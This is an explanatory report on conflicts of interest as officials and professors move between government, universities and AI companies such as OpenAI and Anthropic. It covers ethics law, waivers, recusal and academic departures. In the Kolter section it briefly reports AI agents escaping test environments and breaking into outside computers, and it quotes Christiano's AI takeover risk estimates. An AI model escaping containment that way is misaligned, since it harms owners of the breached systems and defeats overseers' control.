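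It probably didn't matter much in this case. Cuéllar spent less than a year on the Trust and was one of several trustees. In January he had announced plans to return to Stanford in July to lead a research centre and a scholarship programme. Unless those plans changed very early, he probably did not join the Trust expecting to work for Anthropic. Because he resigned from the Trust, he also won't choose the directors who oversee him. Still, Anthropic's announcement mentions no waiting period between the two positions, and other trustees now know that such a move is possible.

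In Anthropic's announcement, Cuéllar said he was joining because democracies should set the terms on which AI advances, and because he could currently do more about this at Anthropic than anywhere else. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, praised his judgement and commitment to the common good, and said she could think of nobody better prepared to work with governments and civil society.

Much of what Anthropic gains is probably credibility. A former judge who has run an international think tank has contacts in many countries and can speak to foreign ministers as more than a company's lobbyist, at least at first. He thought well of the company before he took the executive job. When he joined the Trust, he said Anthropic's leaders had shown "a genuine commitment" to thinking about the effects of their work on society. But he already had a tie to Anthropic by then, so his statement is weaker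 evidence of selection than Ball's paper.

### Dan Driscoll

Dan Driscoll had the shortest gap between leaving government and joining a company. He resigned as Secretary of the Army in September 2026, after 18 months in which he reportedly clashed with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth over promotions and the scale of military modernisation. On 2 November OpenAI announced that he would become its senior counselor for national security modernization, a new position. He advises OpenAI's leaders and outside partners on using AI in defence and cybersecurity, with a focus on American allies, and helps its staff understand what security institutions need.

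*OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Driscoll had pushed as Army secretary to replace custom-built military software with commercial products. That could benefit a company like OpenAI. *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026) notes that in February, while Driscoll was still in office, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Defense Department's classified network. Neither article describes Driscoll as having a role in that agreement, which covered the whole department, not just the Army.

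Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg that Driscoll's appointment continued OpenAI's practice of hiring significant officials to strengthen its relationship with government and its business with agencies. Lee thought the appointment could raise concerns about conflicts of interest. Driscoll did not respond to Rogelberg's request for comment. In OpenAI's announcement, he said he was joining to help the United States and its allies use the technology responsibly. He said the technology would help security staff cut through paperwork and make sense of more information.

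Buying commercial software also helps Microsoft, Palantir and many smaller firms, and there are good reasons to do it, including cost. An official who believes in commercial technology might well introduce such a policy and later want to work for a company that sells it. A charge of favouritism would need evidence that Driscoll treated OpenAI better than its competitors, for example by writing requirements that only its products could meet, and there is no public evidence that he did.

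Hiring Driscoll may not give OpenAI much access to the Pentagon, because he left on bad terms with the man who runs it. Vice President JD Vance is another senior contact, but Driscoll knows him from law school, not from the Army job. His contacts abroad may be more useful. He travelled to Europe several times for talks on ending the war in Ukraine, and OpenAI has opened Daybreak, its cyber defence programme, to Ukraine. As a former Army secretary, he can also explain how a military buys and uses equipment, which most AI engineers have never seen.

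### Could former officials make companies more cautious?

Companies that sell AI to governments need people who understand how officials will use it. For example, an engineer might test a model on tidy documents, while a former official knows that real files are incomplete and that a busy reader may accept the answer unchecked. Hiring that official could prevent a dangerous mistake and help the company recognise when a government customer is asking for something its own lawyers would reject.

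A former official might also be unusually free to object. Someone with an established reputation and a pension has less to lose than a young employee whose savings are mostly in unvested shares, and a well-known general or judge who resigned in protest would embarrass the directors. But a company chooses whom to hire and may prefer people who are unlikely to cause trouble. An adviser also has no power to stop a product unless the company grants it.

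The most promising example is Paul Christiano, who worked at CAISI under two administrations before returning to OpenAI as a director of its foundation. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, including the business. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining the boards of both the foundation and the business, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the latter.

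If Christiano does make OpenAI more cautious, his government service may not be the reason. Before he joined the government, he had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit. His time at CAISI may have given him a better understanding of national security risks or made his warnings harder to dismiss, but he was already concerned about safety. This is another selection effect, in which a cautious person enters government and remains cautious.

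There is no clear public example of a former official persuading a frontier AI company to delay a model, strengthen a safeguard or refuse a contract. Nakasone has had a seat on OpenAI's safety committee since 2024, but there is no public account of him holding back a release. Anthropic, which employs several former members of Biden's National Security Council, refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Former officials might influence that kind of decision, but nothing published shows that they influenced this one.

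Boards and safety teams work largely in private, so an official could have changed a decision without outsiders knowing. Companies have a reason to publicise such cases, because delaying a release would be better proof of caution than appointing a famous board member. They may hold back because they would have to describe the danger or admit that colleagues had wanted to go ahead. OpenAI could make officials' influence easier to check by publishing how many releases its safety committee has delayed, even if it kept the technical reasons secret.

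## Holding a public post and a company post at once

Some people keep a public post while they work for an AI company or invest in one, so their public employer has to deal with the conflict of interest from the first day. Dean Ball and Dan Driscoll, by contrast, had left government before they joined OpenAI.

### Safeguards for people with two roles

Suppose an official owns $100,000 of shares in a company that is bidding for a government contract. Disclosing the shares lets superiors, and perhaps the public, watch for favouritism, but the official still has a financial incentive to favour the company. Selling the shares removes that incentive, provided that somebody will buy them. If the official also works for the company, selling the shares is not enough, because the company would still pay the official a salary.

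The official could instead keep the shares and leave the contract to a colleague, which ethics officials call recusal. An internal information barrier, or ethical wall, also keeps papers and discussions about the contract away from the official. Without one, a recused official might still read a rival's bid in a shared folder and pass it on.

An ethics waiver allows an official to take part in a decision despite owning shares that create a conflict of interest. The conflict remains, but the government has judged it acceptable.

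### What US criminal law forbids

A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part in certain decisions that affect their own finances. The text, reproduced in the National Institutes of Health's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, expressly includes special government employees, whom an agency appoints for at most 130 days in any 365 under looser ethics rules than regular staff. The official must have participated "personally and substantially", but giving advice or making a recommendation can be enough, even if the official never signs anything.

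The law also counts the financial interests of some other people and organisations, which the Office of Government Ethics lists in *18 U.S.C. § 208*. They include the official's spouse, minor children and general partners, any organisation where the official is a director or employee, and anyone with whom the official is negotiating for a job. The government decision must have a close causal link to the effect on the asset, so a remote chance of a gain does not disqualify anyone.

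The statute applies to "particular matters". The clearest examples have named parties, such as a contract with xAI or an investigation of Meta. The statute also covers a rule for all developers of frontier models, because the rule affects a small, identifiable group even though it names nobody. Government lawyers call this a "particular matter of general applicability". The statute does not cover a policy for a large and varied group, such as a cut in income tax. A national AI strategy could be covered or not, depending on how closely it focuses on AI companies.

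An official with many investments in one industry may gain more from general policy than from a decision that names a company, although favouritism is easiest to see in the latter. Suppose an official holds stakes worth $500,000 each in 400 companies. A contract that raised one company's value by half would add $250,000 to the official's holdings, while a policy that raised the value of all 400 by 2 per cent would add $4 million.

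### How a waiver works

The person who appointed an official can waive the ban in section 208. The official must first disclose the interest in full and get the waiver in writing before acting. The appointer must conclude that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's work.

NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported that the White House counsel, David Warrington, gave Jetson Leder-Luis a limited waiver in April 2026. Leder-Luis was deputy head of a White House task force on benefit fraud, and his wife had unvested stock worth a projected $237,558 in Amazon, a major government contractor. Warrington wrote that the interest was "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of Leder-Luis's work.

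The law has another test for special government employees on advisory committees. The government can let them take part if its need for their services outweighs the potential conflict of interest.

An official with a valid waiver can lawfully take part, but still stands to gain or lose just as much. The waiver's value to the public therefore depends on how honestly the person granting it weighed the official's interest. That person usually also wanted to make the appointment, which is a good reason to publish the grounds for the waiver.

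### Three people with two roles

David Sacks, Paul Christiano and Matt Clifford each combined a public post with a private one, under different safeguards.

| | David Sacks | Paul Christiano | Matt Clifford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public post | White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency | Senior technical adviser at CAISI | Chair of ARIA, a UK research funder |
| Private role | General partner at the investment firm Craft Ventures | Director of the OpenAI Foundation | Managing director at Anthropic |
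| Overlap | January 2025 to March 2026 | From September 2026; end unclear | From September 2026; due to end on 6 November |
| Safeguard | Sale of some holdings and waivers for others | Recusal from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations | Recusal and an ethical wall |
| Who approved it | The White House | Not announced | The UK business and science department |
| What happened | Left the post and became co-chair of the president's science council | Still on the foundation's board in November 2026 | Announced his resignation from ARIA within a week |

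### David Sacks

Sacks, a venture capitalist, began work at the White House around 20 January 2025 as a special government employee. He remained a general partner at Craft Ventures, so section 208 applied to the firm's interests as well as his own. Selling only his personal investments would not have removed the conflict.

Sacks's first waiver, dated 5 March 2025, covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. He could work on rules for the whole cryptocurrency industry, but that wording would not let him decide a case about one company in which he had a stake.

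Sacks said he had sold all his cryptocurrency before the administration began. He and Craft Ventures sold more than $200 million of crypto-related investments, at least $85 million of it his own, according to a May 2025 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren. They kept stakes in several private companies, which are harder to sell. Fortune (2025), citing the waiver, reported that Sacks's shares in BitGo, which stores cryptocurrency for clients, made up about 2.5 per cent of his total assets, and those in Lightning Labs, a Bitcoin software developer, about 1.1 per cent.

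Percentages like these can make a large holding look small. For someone with $1 billion, a holding worth 2.5 per cent of their wealth is $25 million, about 100 times the value of the Amazon stock in the Leder-Luis case. Considering an official's total wealth is reasonable, because a billionaire may care less about any given sum. But a decision that raised the value of a $25 million stake by a tenth would still earn its owner $2.5 million.

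The June 2025 waiver dealt with AI. Axios (2025), citing a White House memo posted that month, reported that Sacks was selling his stakes in major AI developers and cloud companies such as xAI and Meta. According to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR story, he had also sold his Amazon stake by December, but he and Craft Ventures still had more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI.

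These sales covered some of the companies that AI policy affects most directly. Many of the remaining firms might gain little from a rule about frontier models, so the number 400 is a weaker measure of the conflict's size than it seems. But some could gain a lot from other policies. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) points out that Craft Ventures has invested in Anduril, a defence contractor, and that Sacks co-wrote the AI Action Plan, which called for the Defense Department to adopt AI widely.

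The campaign group also objects to Sacks's part in a May 2025 deal that let the United Arab Emirates buy 500,000 AI chips from Nvidia and other American companies. The group says he had an investment in the company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. It doesn't say how large the investment was or whether ethics officials had cleared him to work on the deal, so the overlap is not evidence of a breach.

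#### The 130-day limit

Sacks could keep his paid job at Craft Ventures only because he was a special government employee, a status limited to 130 days of service. In September 2025, Warren and seven other Democratic or independent members of Congress wrote to ask him how many days he had served (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). If he had worked every weekday since the inauguration, he would have reached the limit on 25 July. There had been 167 working days by the date of the letter, so he would have needed to take at least 37 off to stay within the limit.

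Craft Ventures said Sacks was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under 130 days. The White House said he counted only the days on which he worked as AI and crypto adviser. Both statements could be true, but under Office of Government Ethics guidance, a day counts if the official does more than trivial government work, wherever he does it. A single long call about chip exports, taken in California, could count as a day. The members of Congress therefore asked for a list of dates and asked whether Sacks answered official emails from outside Washington.

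The limit averages two and a half days a week over a full year. That is enough for an outside expert who advises on a few questions, but tight for someone leading national AI policy. The White House had noted in the March waiver that the looser rules for special government employees assume temporary service.

#### Criticism and defence

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that Sacks had received "sham ethics waivers". Clark thought the waivers lacked rigorous analysis and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance. The comparison is inexact, because someone acting within a valid waiver has not committed a crime to be pardoned. Clark's more important objection is that the White House had not shown why the conflicts were acceptable.

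Sacks responded on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments, and that "it's actually cost me a lot of money to serve". He said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. A finding of no conflicts seems inconsistent with needing a waiver, which section 208 requires only when an official has a disqualifying interest. He may have meant that no conflict remained after the sales and waivers.

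The sales support Sacks's claim that he gave something up, but they don't show whether the holdings he kept affected his advice. In December 2025 he helped shape an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, as OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had wanted. Someone who believed in light regulation might have supported the order without owning any shares. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who opposed Sacks's policies, told NPR that Sacks's judgement bothered him more than the conflicts of interest did, and selling every investment would not have answered that objection.

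Sacks left the adviser post in March 2026. He attributed his departure to the 130-day limit, according to AI Directory, a website that lists AI products and a weak source for this claim. He then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which writes reports and recommendations. The Revolving Door Project counts 12 of the council's 13 members as industry executives or venture capitalists with significant investments in AI.

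In June 2026 Sacks welcomed a revised executive order that cut a voluntary government review of new AI models from 90 days to 30. He called the shorter review a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). The council gives him a less direct role than his old post, but he is still an official adviser on an industry in which he has invested.

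### Paul Christiano

When Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, the foundation described him as a current adviser to CAISI. A footnote to its announcement said he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. It didn't say who in government had approved the arrangement.

Christiano has said that he owns no OpenAI shares, but under section 208 he can have a conflict without owning any. The law also counts the financial interests of an organisation that an official helps to direct. The foundation controls OpenAI's business and has a large stake in it, so a government decision that changed the company's value would also affect the foundation. Tests of other companies' models can matter for the same reason, because customers might switch to OpenAI if CAISI found a serious flaw in a rival's model.

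Axios described Christiano's government job in the past tense, and it also differed from the foundation over his board seats. The foundation's account is more convincing, because a recusal would be pointless if he had already left CAISI.

He may have left CAISI since then, though there appears to have been no public announcement. In November, Patel (2026) introduced him in *Paul Christiano*, an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, as head of the Alignment Research Center and mentioned his government work only as a past job. But Patel also called him the former head of the whole US institute, when he had been its head of AI safety, so the introduction is not a reliable record of his job titles.

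Some AI safety researchers feared that a seat on OpenAI's board would make Christiano less willing to criticise the company. His public statements offer some evidence on this. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year. He also wrote that his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular.

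Two months later, Christiano told Patel more bluntly that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently had "extremely unsophisticated actors" inside their systems, and that developers should stop improving their training methods until their security was better (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

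The two estimates may not measure exactly the same thing, and he had seen new evidence between them. Even so, he publicly asked the company he directs to halt part of its research, so he is not staying quiet to please it. His private advice and votes could still be milder or harsher than his interviews.

### Matt Clifford

Since July 2022, Clifford had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. He had also helped build British AI policy, including the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the taskforce that became UK AISI. On 2 September 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted him as saying that decisions about AI's impact "shouldn't be made by any one actor" and that Anthropic took this seriously.

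Clifford planned to stay at ARIA. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had formally reviewed the arrangement, and that he was to step back from any ARIA business that might create a conflict of interest. Anthropic said he had no involvement in its commercial discussions with ARIA and could not see them. ARIA's executives handled those discussions behind an ethical wall, with outside lawyers.

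ARIA has a licence to use Anthropic's technology, as it does with other AI providers, so the safeguards addressed a real commercial relationship. The Next Web doesn't give the licence's value, and it might cover a few staff accounts or something much larger.

Two days after Clifford's announcement, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called the two roles "a clear conflict of interest", noting that much of the research ARIA funds is related to AI. She asked what assessment the government had made and how it would stop Clifford from sharing commercially valuable information, intentionally or otherwise. She also asked whether a conflict could ever be too large for recusal to manage.

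On 7 September Clifford said he would resign so that his new job wouldn't distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) reported that he agreed to remain until 6 November, with "appropriate safeguards", at the request of the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds. Nobody has alleged that he did anything improper, and both ARIA and Anthropic say the ethical wall held.

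The resignation did not satisfy MPs. The same day, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, sent Reynolds a letter, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He asked what criteria the department had used, whether it had considered how the arrangement would look to the public, and whether it would publish its assessment. Byrne wanted an answer by 11 September and Onwurah by 18 September. The government doesn't appear to have published a reply to either.

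The government had been more open when Clifford, already chair of ARIA, became the prime minister's unpaid adviser on AI. In January 2025 a minister told Parliament that Clifford had declared his outside interests and agreed safeguards with the top civil servant in the science department, and that these were on the government's website (Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025) reproduces the answer). Publishing the 2026 assessment in the same way would have let MPs challenge its reasoning before he started at Anthropic.

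The British government had put Clifford in charge of ARIA, a public agency, and was also among the governments he would deal with for Anthropic. Staying out of ARIA's contract with the company would not have removed this part of the conflict.

### How much of the job recusal removes

An official who oversees an industry of 100 similar companies gives up about 1 per cent of the work by recusing themselves from decisions about one of them. Frontier AI has far fewer companies. A government tester who divides their time equally between five developers and joins the board of one would give up 20 per cent of the job by recusing themselves from that company's tests. If an ethics official decided that results for its four rivals also matter to the company, the tester would have to stay out of all the testing.

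Christiano's recusal went nearly that far. His NIST profile, *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, describes his job as designing and running tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that matter to national security. He could no longer take part in those tests. He might still advise CAISI on research or recruitment. But even general guidance on how to test models would affect OpenAI, and it is unclear from the foundation's footnote whether the recusal covers such guidance.

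The arrangement may still have been worthwhile for CAISI. An hour of advice from a leading researcher could be useful even if that person can't work on tests, and a broad recusal is much easier to enforce than one that requires a separate judgement about each rival. But CAISI shouldn't count him as a tester when deciding whether it has enough skilled people.

If Sacks had recused himself from everything that affected the AI industry, he would have had almost nothing to do as an AI adviser. The White House could have asked him to sell more of his holdings, limited him to questions unrelated to them, or appointed somebody else. Instead it granted him waivers, which kept his expertise but accepted his conflict of interest. Whether that was justified depends on how hard he would have been to replace, and many people who understand AI policy don't have hundreds of technology investments.

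If Clifford's recusal covered little more than the licence and other dealings with Anthropic, it seems to have removed much less of his job, and he could still have done most of it. But to address Onwurah's wider concern, he might have had to stay out of AI research funding altogether, and ARIA would then have lost his judgement on the subject he knew best.

### What recusal cannot remove

People who leave the room during a discussion can still use what they already know. A research funder's chair learns which ideas look promising, which projects are failing and what the government plans to support next. This knowledge could help a company choose its own research or decide how to approach ministers, even if no one passes on a document. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, told the Guardian that former officials who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can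 weaken the government's position when it later wants to argue for caution.

An ethical wall can keep new information from someone, but it can't remove what they already know. It also requires someone else to screen the information. Clifford could not have decided for himself which Anthropic papers to avoid without learning what was in them, so an ARIA colleague or lawyer would have had to sort them.

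The colleagues who take over a decision from a recused person may not be fully independent either. An executive negotiating with Anthropic would know that the agency's chair worked there, and might hesitate to push for better terms even if the chair never mentioned it. Outside lawyers reduce this problem because their careers don't depend on the chair, but they usually only advise, and the executive still decides. It would be safer for someone who doesn't report to the recused person to make the decision and record the reasons.

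Christiano's promise to recuse himself kept him out of CAISI's decisions about OpenAI, but it didn't limit what he could do at OpenAI. If he knew from government work how another company's safeguards had failed, confidentiality rules could stop him from repeating the details, but that knowledge might still shape the questions he asked on OpenAI's safety committee. This could make OpenAI's models safer, but it could also give the company an advantage that its rivals had not agreed to when they let the government test their models.

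Loyalty is even harder to manage, because it may have nothing to do with money. Someone can sell every share and still want a former employer to succeed, or believe that its approach to AI is right. If that belief is why they joined the company, recusal cannot keep it out of their general advice. An agency can get advice from people with different ties and publish its reasons, so that others can check the argument without trusting the adviser.

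Onwurah asked when recusal is not enough. At least part of the answer is that a person should give up one of the roles if the conflict covers most of the work they were appointed to do, or if everyone who could take over a decision reports to them. Sacks's post met the first condition. Clifford's may have met the second, depending on how much authority he had over the executives behind the wall. The department's unpublished assessment might show this.

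## Professors who work with or for AI companies

Professors can often work for an AI company without resigning from their university. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and Anton Korinek works at Anthropic while on leave from the University of Virginia. Legislators and reporters value professors' opinions partly because tenure, a post that a university can end only in limited circumstances, leaves them free to say unwelcome things. But tenure doesn't protect the salary, data or computing power that a company provides.

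### What companies give and can take back

| Arrangement | What the professor gets | What the company can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Full departure | Salary, shares, inside data and computing power | The job and any unvested shares |
| Leave of absence | The same, with a university post to return to | The company job and unvested shares, but not the university post |
| Joint appointment | Two employers at once | The company half of the pay and access |
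| Consulting | Fees and some inside knowledge | Future work |
| Board seat | Confidential information and a vote | The seat, if other directors can remove them |
| Research grant | Money for students and equipment | Renewal |
| Computing power or unreleased models | Experiments that they could not otherwise run | Access, sometimes at short notice |

Before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta let established academics keep their university posts while working for the companies, according to Fortune (2025).

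Access to a company's models can make a professor more dependent on the company than funding does. Suppose a laboratory spends $500,000 a year, including $100,000 from a company grant. If the grant ends, the professor has to cut a fifth of the budget or find another funder. If the same professor is studying an unreleased model and the company ends access, no other funder can restore that access, and the work stops at least until the company releases the model.

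More research now depends on such access. Chesterman and Loy argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that universities find it increasingly hard to examine, reproduce or contest the leading models because companies keep them private.

Part-time work is difficult to count. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 American AI researchers to Census Bureau employment records from 2001 to 2021. About 9.9 per cent of those at universities had more than one job before 2017, and 11.5 per cent did afterwards. The true share is probably higher, because the records leave out consulting fees.

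### How many leave

Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. Of these, 149 took industry jobs and 62 founded startups. That is about 14 departures a year.

The pace seems to have increased. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (爱范儿, July 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, cited The Atlantic's rough count of at least 80 current or former professors at just four leading AI companies. That count includes people who moved years ago, so it can't be compared directly with Gofman and Jin's yearly average.

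*美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a summary by 张 of reporting by The Information, covers four professors who moved to AI companies in 2026. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta, Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California took academic leave to work at Google DeepMind.

Companies are also hiring professors from outside computer science. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reported that Chad Jones of Stanford had joined Anthropic and Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago had joined Google, both on leave. Sarah Soule, dean of Jones's business school at Stanford, has said she worries about losing faculty to AI companies (The News International, *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, 2026).

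The best long-run figures include junior researchers as well as professors. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of university AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 per cent over the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from 4.4 per cent in 2010 to 6.6 per cent in 2021. Many of those who moved were PhD students or others without permanent posts, so the figures reflect where young researchers start their careers more than they reflect professors resigning. According to Stanford's AI Index, quoted by 爱范儿, industry and academia each hired about 41 per cent of new AI PhDs in 2011, but by 2022 industry hired 70.7 per cent and academia 20 per cent.

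Pay is an obvious reason to go. Akcigit and colleagues found that the inflation-adjusted pay threshold for the top 1 per cent of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 a year in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021. At universities it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. These figures leave out unexercised stock options, so the actual gap was larger. Offers since then have gone much higher. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, an essay republished on Schneier on Security.

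Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there. He told The Information that it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to a poorly equipped university laboratory. Older data give his prediction some support. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of researchers who moved to industry remained there over the next five years.

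### What happens to their research

Researchers who move to industry publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left a university for industry with people of similar age, in the same field, who moved between universities. They followed both groups from three years before the move to three years after. Both groups had chosen to change jobs, which reduces the selection effect.

Three years after moving, those in industry were publishing about 65 per cent fewer papers than expected from the comparison group. They also received more than six times as many patents, though from a low base. Their chance of getting any patent in a given year rose by only six percentage points. Their earnings rose 63 per cent more than those of people who moved between universities.

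The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the move, which makes it less likely that the leavers were already losing interest in publishing. Some may still have chosen industry because they had decided to stop writing papers, in which case the job did not cause the whole drop.

Roman Jurowetzki and three co-authors studied the content of scholars' research as well as its quantity. In 2025 they reported that scholars who moved to industry later produced less novel research. Akcigit and colleagues cite this finding as the closest to their own.

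Both results concern technical research. Akcigit and colleagues counted people as AI researchers if they published mostly in fields such as machine learning and computer vision, which leaves out nearly all the economists, lawyers and philosophers who write about AI policy. An economist whom a company hires to publish reports might well write more after moving. In that case, the worry is what the reports cover and whether the company can block their publication.

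### Company money inside universities

Companies also fund researchers who stay at universities. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences for company names. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Public bodies and nonprofits funded about half of all papers between 2018 and 2022. The true industry share is probably higher, because authors sometimes forget to mention company support and may not acknowledge free computing power.

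According to Gnewuch and Ruas, 12 per cent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. These percentages are misleading because they match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers, and the h5-index sets a different threshold for each group. It is the largest number *h* for which *h* papers have at least *h* citations each, so an industry-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, while a publicly funded one needed 893. Median citations are a fairer comparison, at 86 for industry-funded papers, 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none. But companies may fund people whose work would have attracted attention anyway.

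The study's evidence that industry-funded research is inward-looking is also weaker than it first appears. Industry-funded papers cited one another more than other papers cited them, by about two percentage points, but publicly funded and unfunded papers had an even stronger tendency to cite their own group. Industry-funded papers drew on a slightly narrower range of subjects, with 77 per cent of their citations going to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75 per cent for papers with other funding and 72 per cent for unfunded papers. Work funded by public bodies and nonprofits tended to be more theoretical.

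### Which questions, and which answers

Company support can change which questions professors study without changing their answers. Suppose a company gives economists its records of how people use a chatbot. They might write several honest papers about which tasks people use it for, but none about employers who cut jobs, because the records don't cover that. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time, told Tiku that researchers can't tell from usage data whether an AI agent is about to replace a worker, but they could tell by watching a company redesign its work to eliminate that person.

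An effect on the answers researchers reach would be more serious. A researcher could test for this by giving the same question and data to teams with and without company ties, then checking whether the tied teams reported less harm. Neither Akcigit and colleagues nor Gnewuch and Ruas attempted this; they measured papers, patents, topics and citations.

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla have compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier research which found that 59 per cent of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company. This figure measures how common the ties are, but it counts a paper with one such author out of ten the same as a paper whose authors all have them. It doesn't establish that the ties changed any paper's conclusions.

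Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who has publicly vowed never to work for a big technology company, thinks the chance of a job is enough to narrow research agendas and policy recommendations. Speaking from his former office at MIT, he told Tiku that most people on the floor had in mind "a future in which they work for Anthropic". Economists have studied the same incentive in patent examiners, but Casper's evidence is his own impression of his colleagues. He would accept AI companies' money if it came through a third party.

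The most direct allegation comes from Brad Carson, a former university president. He told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry had forbidden them to publish. He didn't name the companies, so nobody can check the claim. Carson chairs a political fundraising group backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI companies, so he doesn't oppose the industry as a whole.

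A company that blocks papers can mislead the public even if every researcher is honest. Imagine its economists complete ten studies, and five find that AI harms workers while five find that it doesn't. If the company blocks three of the unfavourable ones, outsiders see five reassuring studies and two worrying ones. Someone checking the seven published papers for errors would find nothing wrong.

### Zico Kolter

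Kolter's position gives him formal power over a company, which a grant or consulting contract rarely does. His committee has the final say on releasing new models, including Astra in September 2026, according to *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site CNMO科技.

By the time of that article, OpenAI was under scrutiny for several incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into outside computers. Kolter had not commented on them publicly, and OpenAI had not answered reporters' questions about his views. Directors often stay quiet in public so that they can argue frankly in private, so his silence doesn't mean that he was satisfied. But it also meant that the public did not hear whether he thought the incidents should have delayed a release, which he could have told reporters if he were a Carnegie Mellon professor with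 no role at OpenAI.

Directors can speak out, as Paul Christiano, a fellow member of the committee, has done in his public warnings. When he joined, Christiano also wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That is a sensible standard for the committee too. A professor's presence on it is much weaker evidence of safety than a record of changes it has required the company to make.

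Kolter's independence also depends on what OpenAI pays him, whether he holds any shares and what conditions Carnegie Mellon has set. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement of Christiano's appointment names Kolter as the committee's chair but gives none of these details. A fee would not be improper, since the work is demanding, but a large one would give him more to lose by objecting.

### Anton Korinek

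In June 2025, Korinek joined a council that advises Anthropic on AI's economic effects. He described this as part of his effort to inform decision-makers about the "economic implications of what they are creating" (UVA Darden, 2025). He still planned to teach a new course on the economics of AI. In March 2026, he took leave to join the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, where he leads research on how very advanced AI could change the economy.

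Anthropic disclosed his leave when it announced the appointment, but not his pay, any shares or his right to publish. Whether he can publish without a manager's approval matters most, because his job is to inform the public.

In July 2026 Korinek and three others organised *We Must Act Now*, a statement warning that AI could bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution in far less time. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it at first, including 16 Nobel laureates (Buie-Moltz (2026), in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*). The other organisers came from Stanford, the University of Toronto and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

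The statement's message is close to Anthropic's view that extremely powerful AI will arrive sooner than most people expect. Selection could easily explain this, because Korinek was writing about the economics of advanced AI before he had any role at Anthropic, and a company with that view would naturally want to hire him. The statement also draws attention to possible job losses, which is unflattering to the industry.

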